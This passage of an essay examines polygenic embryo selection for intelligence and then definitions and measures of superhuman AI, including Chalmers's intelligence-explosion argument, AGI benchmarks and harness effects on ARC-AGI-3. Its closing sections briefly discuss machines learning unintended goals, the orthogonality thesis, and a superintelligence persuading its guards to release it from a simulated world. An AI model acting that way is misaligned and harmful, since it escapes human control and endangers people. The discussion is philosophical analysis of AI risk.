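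Nucleus launched a new set of models in September 2026, and its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the one for intelligence could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that the company's white paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. A couple who didn't use the service would get an average embryo, not the lowest one, so the expected gain is about 7 points. Even that is a striking claim, because Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of that size from ten embryos only after genetic studies had reached about ten million people, and Nucleus trained its score on data from about 500,000. Better statistical methods and the adjustment for test error may account for much of the difference.

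A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the most intelligent embryo. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the decision also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, and that Nucleus will appeal. The company's own figures support the watchdog on intelligence. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in ability between siblings. If that is right, and scores and ability both follow normal curves, the higher-scoring of two embryos would be the more intelligent about 64 percent of the time. The highest-scoring of five would be the most intelligent in about 38 percent of families, compared with 20 percent if the parents chose at random.

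The average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues work through an optimistic case, in which parents of average IQ use a score that explains 15 percent of the variance in IQ to choose among ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but 95 percent of such children would fall between about 88 and 125, and about a quarter would be below the population average. For height, they had real data from 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of them.

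The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents fertility doctors, calls ranking embryos by polygenic scores unproven even for disease. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) advises clinics not to offer it and says that nobody should use it to select for traits such as intelligence. ASRM is right about what clinics can promise a couple, but its warning doesn't show that the average gain is zero, and the sibling data suggest that it isn't.

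### Genes with several effects

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, which biologists call pleiotropy. Parents who choose an embryo for one trait therefore also change the odds for others. Suppose the scores for two traits have a correlation of 0.2 among a couple's embryos. Out of five embryos, the one with the highest score on the first trait will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on that trait and about 0.23 above the mean on the second.

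Karavani and colleagues report that genetic variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. They also note that breeding dairy cattle and broiler chickens for production and growth led to serious health problems in both.

Later evidence on intelligence is more reassuring. In the newest validation, siblings with higher scores reported better health and had a lower risk of several heart and metabolic diseases. Among several thousand American children, those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. But that study compared children from different families, whose income and upbringing also differ, and a questionnaire about traits may miss effects on the few children with a diagnosis. The side effects of a gain of a few points are probably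 small, whether good or bad, but this is harder to assume for much larger changes in the same variants.

### Going far beyond the present range

Some proposals aim for much larger gains than picking the best embryo from one batch. *Embryo selection*, an online essay, surveys several ways of engineering complex human traits. One is to repeat the selection in a laboratory by turning cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, making new embryos from those and choosing again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Another is to edit hundreds of variants in a single embryo. Neither is available to parents, and in 2019 Karavani and colleagues thought that making human eggs from stem cells was not close to being usable.

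A gain of 100 points can stand for such an aim, though the IQ scale has no clear meaning that far from the mean. At 3.9 points a round, it would take 26 rounds if every round worked as well as the first. In practice, the embryos would become more closely related, leaving less variation to select from.

The prediction would be much less secure for a gain of 100 points. A polygenic score is calculated as if each variant's effect did not depend on a person's other variants. This works fairly well among existing people, and choosing the top-scoring of five embryos keeps a child within the range seen in existing people, because the gain of 3.9 points is less than the score's standard deviation of 4.7. A gain of 100 points is 21 standard deviations. Nobody has ever had such a genome, so researchers have no data on whether the variants' effects would still add up or would interfere with one another.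 Editing has a further problem, because many variants in a score only lie near the one that affects the brain. Selection still works because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing.

Repeated selection in farm animals can take a trait well past where it began, so a very large gain in intelligence may be possible. But other parts of the animal may not keep up. Someone could accept the evidence for a gain of a few IQ points without knowing whether an embryo designed for a gain of 100 would become a genius or a very sick child.

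### What each standard implies

Suppose that both gains were real. The standards then give the following verdicts.

| Standard | A few points | 100 points | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected-effect function | No verdict without knowing the function | No verdict | Why human intelligence evolved |
| Natural goodness | An improvement only below the level a human life needs | No verdict | How much intelligence a human life needs |
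| Catholic account | Good if the whole person gains, but not by this method | Doubtful | Whether the child's capacity for love and friendship suffers |
| Welfarist account | Probably a slight improvement | Unknown | Whether siblings with higher scores have better lives |
| All-purpose means | An improvement | Unknown | How many likely plans of life the change would harm |
| Reversal test | Opponents must explain why the average embryo is best | The same demand, with less force | Evidence that the present level is a peak |
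| Agar's limit | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Whether such a mind could share ordinary human experiences |

If parents kept choosing embryos by their scores, the chosen variants would be there because they correlate with good results on a reasoning test. Under Wright's broad formula for the selected-effect theory, producing those results would then become the variants' function. A child who did well on the test would be serving that function, but parents could learn little from this about what is good for the child.

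Foot's standard supports selection most clearly for a child who would otherwise struggle to learn a language or follow a story. Polygenic scores are least useful for that child. Karavani and colleagues note that the scores leave out the very rare variants behind some severe intellectual disabilities, and predict the low end of the range less well than the middle and top. If all of a couple's embryos would grow into people of ordinary ability, Foot's theory gives no reason to prefer the one with the highest score. That could change if ordinary life required more intelligence, such as if nobody could rent a home or see a doctor without understanding complicated contracts.

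The Catholic view judges the gain in intelligence separately from the method. Somewhat better reasoning could help a person search for truth, and the Vatican does not object when a school provides it. But the Church rejects IVF and the discarding of embryos, so no evidence about IQ would make embryo selection acceptable, though a safe drug with the same effect might be.

### Choosing between possible children

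Embryo selection determines which of several possible children a couple will have, without making any of them more intelligent. This complicates the welfarist account, which compares better and worse lives for the same person. Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents ought to select the best children they can, which extends the comparison to different people. Someone with a person-affecting view can reject this extension, because the selected child's alternative was never to exist, rather than to have a lower IQ.

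The evidence on well-being supports only a weak welfarist verdict. People with higher ability do better on most measured outcomes, but in the newest validation study, siblings with higher scores were not significantly happier, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The verdict also depends on whether the couple already need IVF. If they do, they would pay only for a test, but if they are fertile, the woman would undergo an invasive treatment for a gain of perhaps 3 IQ points.

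The argument that intelligence is an all-purpose means suits this case better, because parents choosing an embryo know nothing about the life their child will want. But the argument fails for a gain of 100 IQ points, because it relies on knowing which plans people tend to have, and nobody knows what someone that intelligent would want to do.

Under the reversal test, someone who opposes choosing the embryo with the highest score must say whether choosing the lowest would be better. Hardly anyone would say yes, so someone who objects that higher intelligence would be harmful has to explain why the average embryo is the best choice. Many opponents can answer easily because their objection isn't about the level of intelligence. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, worries that parents will have false expectations and treat the child as a product. Both worries apply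 equally to a couple who choose the lowest score, so Ishii is not defending the present level and the test does not count against him.

Agar would not object to a gain of a few points, which would leave a child well within the human range. His case against a gain of 100 points needs some adjustment, because an embryo has no interests or attachments to lose. Agar could answer that the child would still miss much of what people value, such as a friendship between equals or a joke shared with her parents. Her parents would also lose something if they could no longer understand her by the time she was six. This reply is plausible, but it would be much weaker if many children like her grew up together.

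### Where the choice of standard decides

If embryo selection raised intelligence by a few points without side effects, the standards would conflict less than their defenders do. Agar and Savulescu could both accept the gain, and Foot's theory gives no reason to forbid it. None of these positions requires specifying the best level of intelligence. The Catholic objection doesn't either, because it concerns what happens to the embryos.

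The standards can give different answers when higher predicted intelligence comes with a higher risk of illness. Suppose embryo A is predicted to have 4 more IQ points than embryo B, but has a 1.2 percent risk of anorexia compared with B's 1.0 percent. By Foot's standard, B is the better choice, because ordinary intelligence is enough and an illness is a defect. For a welfarist, the choice depends on how much each difference affects well-being. If each IQ point adds 0.1 points of well-being and anorexia takes away 30, then A gains 0.4 and loses 0.002 × 30 = 0.06, so A is better. If intelligence adds nothing to well-being, B is better. Better evidence about happiness could therefore reverse the welfarist's answer, but not Foot's.

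The choice of standard matters even more for a gain of 100 points. Agar rejects such a gain even if the child would be healthy and content. A welfarist who was sure the child would be happy would have to approve. Someone who shared Land's view that intelligence should increase without limit would approve even if the child were miserable. More accurate polygenic scores couldn't settle the dispute, because the three disagree about what the extra intelligence is worth.

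Several objections to embryo selection would remain even if everyone agreed on a standard for minds. Some people believe embryos have a right to life. ASRM points out that insurance doesn't cover the test, so only people who can afford it can have it, and that parents may restrict a child's opportunities because of her scores. These objections also apply to selection for health.

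## Machines beyond human level

Embryo selection might add a few points to a child's IQ, but AI companies are trying to build machines that surpass everyone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition compares machines with people and doesn't identify a best mind. Suppose people score 1 in both science and persuasion, while one machine scores 20 in science and 10 in persuasion, and another scores the reverse. If these were the only domains of interest, both machines would be superintelligent, although neither would beat the other in both domains.

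The statistician I. J. Good had set a stricter standard in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. A machine that is ahead in every activity is ahead overall, however anyone weights the activities. But Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality rules out such a machine if every computable task counts. The phrase "of interest" in Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by excluding tasks nobody cares about, such as earning a reward for doing nothing, but someone still has to decide which tasks those are.

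### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an explicit argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

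1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers adds that a war, a decision to stop, or something else may prevent any of the steps. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

The second step requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve. Ordinary human reproduction doesn't qualify, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Simulating a human brain might not qualify either, since beyond some point a better simulation is only a more exact copy. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so a machine that reached human level by either method would probably soon have a more intelligent successor.

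The third step depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he suspects that small gains in design ability can lead to large breakthroughs.

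The argument doesn't depend on there being a best possible mind, but it would fail if there were one close to the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. The evidence that energy and the width of the pelvis limit human brains supports him, because these limits don't apply to computers. He also considers whether people are at a local peak, where no small change would make them more intelligent. He replies that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so at least one small change is likely to help, and that engineers can also jump to a very different design. This is plausible, but the number of possible changes doesn't show that the useful ones are easy to find.

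### The argument without a common measure

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't mention it. This version requires two capacities, G and H. People must be able to build machines with more G than they have themselves, and having more G must make a machine better at building machines with still more G. H must be something people care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H a specific kind of reasoning. A pluralist who sees no common scale for ants, elephants and people could accept this version, because it compares systems only on particular capacities.

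The link between G and H can be weak. Suppose H rises by one point for every tenfold increase in G, and G grows by 10 percent per generation. Each extra point of H then takes about 24 generations. Chalmers's premises guarantee that H will reach any given level if G keeps growing, but not that it will do so quickly. He also accepts that design skill is unlikely to go along with happiness, although it might go along with the ability to create happy systems.

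Without a common measure, how fast intelligence appears to grow still depends on the scale. If G doubles with each generation, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, growth looks explosive. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so growth looks steady and the percentage gain shrinks each time. Chalmers recognises this problem and restricts the argument to scales that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence. But intuitions about people and mice offer little guidance on how far apart two machines are when both program better than anyone alive. It would be clearer to measure something with its own unit, such as the time a machine needs to write a particular working program, although someone would have to choose the program.

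Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A machine might become far better at programming without getting better at settling a border dispute. The argument therefore supports a rapid rise in certain skills more than it supports superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires superiority in virtually every domain of interest. Chalmers thinks abilities will correlate enough to make an explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

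### Purposes from makers and users

Unlike the human beings in Hauskeller's argument, machines have purposes given by people, so a machine can be better or worse at doing what its makers want. Its makers can still disagree about what that is, as Hauskeller's two car buyers did about fuel and safety.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, repeats its mission to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term. He also writes that AI should help people achieve their own goals. Those goals can differ from what the market pays for. For example, a woman learning French for pleasure may want a machine that makes her find the words herself, even if a company would pay more for one that translates instantly.

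Tasks can be weighted by their economic value, but this leaves out unpaid work such as looking after one's own parents. The weights also change when machines take over a task. Suppose people earn $50 billion a year from translation and $50 billion from plumbing, and a machine then does all the translation for $1 billion. At the old prices the machine does half the work by value, but at the new prices it does only about 2 percent. Using prices from a particular date would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the date.

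Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, criticise the emphasis on economic value. They cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Their larger complaint is that the shared term hides disagreement about what AI is for. They argue that any definition of intelligence, like any definition of health, involves a view about which abilities are desirable. They give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example of a definition presented as neutral. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, chosen with the help of the people the technology will affect.

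They consider the objection that researchers only need a better definition of AGI. In their view, that wouldn't help enough. People mostly want AGI as a goal to unite the field, which they think needs a variety of goals, and hype now surrounds the word. If researchers must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is hardly easier to define, as disputes about well-being show, though they propose democratic ways of settling what it means. They are right that every definition of AGI involves values. But a definition can still be useful if its weights are explicit, because anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and see whether the ranking changes.

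### Comparing machines with an educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on mental tests. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score, and 100 percent means AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, which the company has since surpassed.

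| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

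A machine that scores 100 percent, the maximum on this test, isn't necessarily the best possible mind. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. The test has no higher mathematics score to give for that. It can measure how close a machine comes to an educated adult in each ability, but it can't rank two machines that are both well beyond that level.

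*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework for fixing its ten abilities in advance, so a company can't pass its system by testing only what the system does well. The paper also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a machine that performs only when prompted would qualify.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total may mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90 percent but has a kind of amnesia because it can't store long-term memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison doesn't fit a total in which a strong part makes up for a weak one.

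Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten abilities and their equal weights but combines the scores differently. If each ability has a score s between 0 and 100, the general formula for an average of n scores is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores. A machine that scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric mean of 0. A machine that scores 80 in all ten gets 80 on both measures, so it ranks below the first machine on the ordinary average but above it on the geometric mean.

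Using an earlier total of 58 percent for GPT-5, Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 16 percent. By his preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7. The figure of 16 depends heavily on how he handles GPT-5's zero for storing memories, which makes its true geometric mean zero. He replaces that zero with a millionth of the full score. Using a hundredth instead would have given about 39 percent.

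He also imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose score for storing memories rises from 0 to 30 while its other scores stay the same. Its ordinary average would rise only from 58 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Whether the improvement is small or huge depends on the job, since managing a building site for a year requires long-term memory but translating single letters doesn't.

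Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning benchmark, which were about 10 and 18 percent in two versions. This is weak evidence, because similar percentages on different tests may not measure the same thing.

### A scale without a top score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. The model's expected score is

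1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A model 2 units better should score 88 percent, and one 4 units better, 98 percent. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests.

The scale has no top, because researchers can keep adding harder benchmarks. It can therefore rank machines that would all get full marks on a test of human abilities. But Epoch chose the zero point and the size of the units, so it makes no sense to say that a model with twice the score is twice as intelligent. Chalmers's difficulty with rescaling applies here too. The index also gives each model a single score for ability, which works well as long as models improve at most things together. It would describe a specialist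 such as AlphaFold poorly.

### One model with two scores

Benchmarks test a model together with its harness, the software that connects it to the test. The harness determines what the model sees, what it can remember between steps and which tools it can use. In September 2026, changing the harness made a large difference to the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games.

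ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for Astra. Buntz (2026) reported both results on 3 September in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The scores varied with the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

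| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI had reported in July that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled that model's score.

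TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score, so the change of harness doesn't account for all of Astra's progress.

Both scores are useful. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the same conditions for each, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Someone who wants to use Astra cares about how well it works with its own equipment. The Provider Adapter is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their unwritten thoughts between moves. Hendrycks and colleagues might give its score less weight, because the Provider Adapter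 resembles what they call "capability contortions", workarounds such as using long contexts to compensate for poor long-term memory. But people also rely on notebooks and calendars, and we don't usually consider a doctor less competent for keeping good records.

The comparison with people also depends on whether one counts actions, money or energy. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. That run cost $17,332. People may have been much cheaper, since ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At that rate, the cost of Astra's run would have paid for more than 1,350 attempts. People would look cheaper still if one counted only energy, because ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy a player's brain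 uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious and posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. His claim couldn't be tested without a definition of AGI, and Gary Marcus, who had helped write the definition based on ten abilities, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions.

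### Whether intelligence brings its own goal

A machine may pursue something other than what its makers wanted. Chalmers explains that programmers can control a machine's goals by writing them directly, but if the machine learns its goals, its makers can influence them only indirectly, for example by rewarding some of its actions. This would matter less if sufficiently intelligent machines always arrived at good goals.

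The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012 and Land rejects, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand chemistry, economics and human psychology better than anyone and use that knowledge to make paperclips. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. A company that trains a model on human writing and rewards it for helping people has some reason to expect the model to have different goals from the paperclip machine's.

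A simple design shows why the thesis is plausible. A machine predicts the results of each available action, scores those results and takes the action with the highest score. If an engineer reversed the scores, the machine would pursue the opposite goal with the same skill, because the part that predicts is separate from the part that scores. Chalmers agrees that such designs are possible, at least for limited systems, but he doesn't think it's obvious that every AI will work this way, or that people do.

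Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They can argue that a machine better than us at discovering truths would also discover moral ones, such as that it shouldn't turn people into paperclips. Chalmers traces a version of this idea to Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion would also be a morality explosion. David Hume held instead that a being can be perfectly rational whatever it values. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

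The realist's argument works only if there are moral truths, the machine can find them, and it cares about what it finds. People sometimes know that a lie is wrong and tell it anyway, and a machine might study ethics only to predict how people will react to its actions. A realist may answer that anyone who fully understood why an act was wrong would have a reason not to do it, and would be irrational to ignore that reason. This may be true, but the paperclip machine could be irrational in this sense and still plan just as well. If we called a machine intelligent only when it acted morally, we would still need a word for the planning ability that makes an immoral machine dangerous.

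Even if moral realism is true, it might not be reassuring. Chalmers notes that creating an objectively better species might be morally preferable to preserving and enhancing our own. A machine that reached this conclusion might be moral and still threaten us.

### What makes such machines dangerous or good

A machine can be dangerous without being the best possible mind, or even generally intelligent, if one of its harmful abilities exceeds the defences against it. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They think either could arrive before AGI. To prevent such harm, people need to compare particular abilities of machines with particular defences, which they can do without agreeing on an overall measure of intelligence.

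A machine could endanger people without hating them. Chalmers gives the example of a very powerful system that values scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence. He doesn't expect people to survive for long alongside it. He also doubts that its makers could keep a superintelligence inside a simulated world, because it could persuade anyone who communicates with it to let it out. That danger depends on how persuasive the machine is relative to its guards' ability to resist.

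The benefits of superhuman machines don't depend on an optimum or a natural purpose either. A machine that found a cure for malaria would be valuable because the cure would save lives. Its makers would need evidence that its benefits would outweigh its risks, but they wouldn't have to show that intelligence is good for its own sake.

The claim that more intelligence is good in itself depends on a premise about what is valuable. Chalmers mentions that replacing humans with machines might be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Someone who thinks value depends on happiness would prefer a world of happy people to one of brilliant but miserable machines. A cosmic purpose such as Kurzweil's and the Vatican's view that the human intellect is made for truth would each supply a different premise. Higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 or Epoch's index can't show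 which premise is true.
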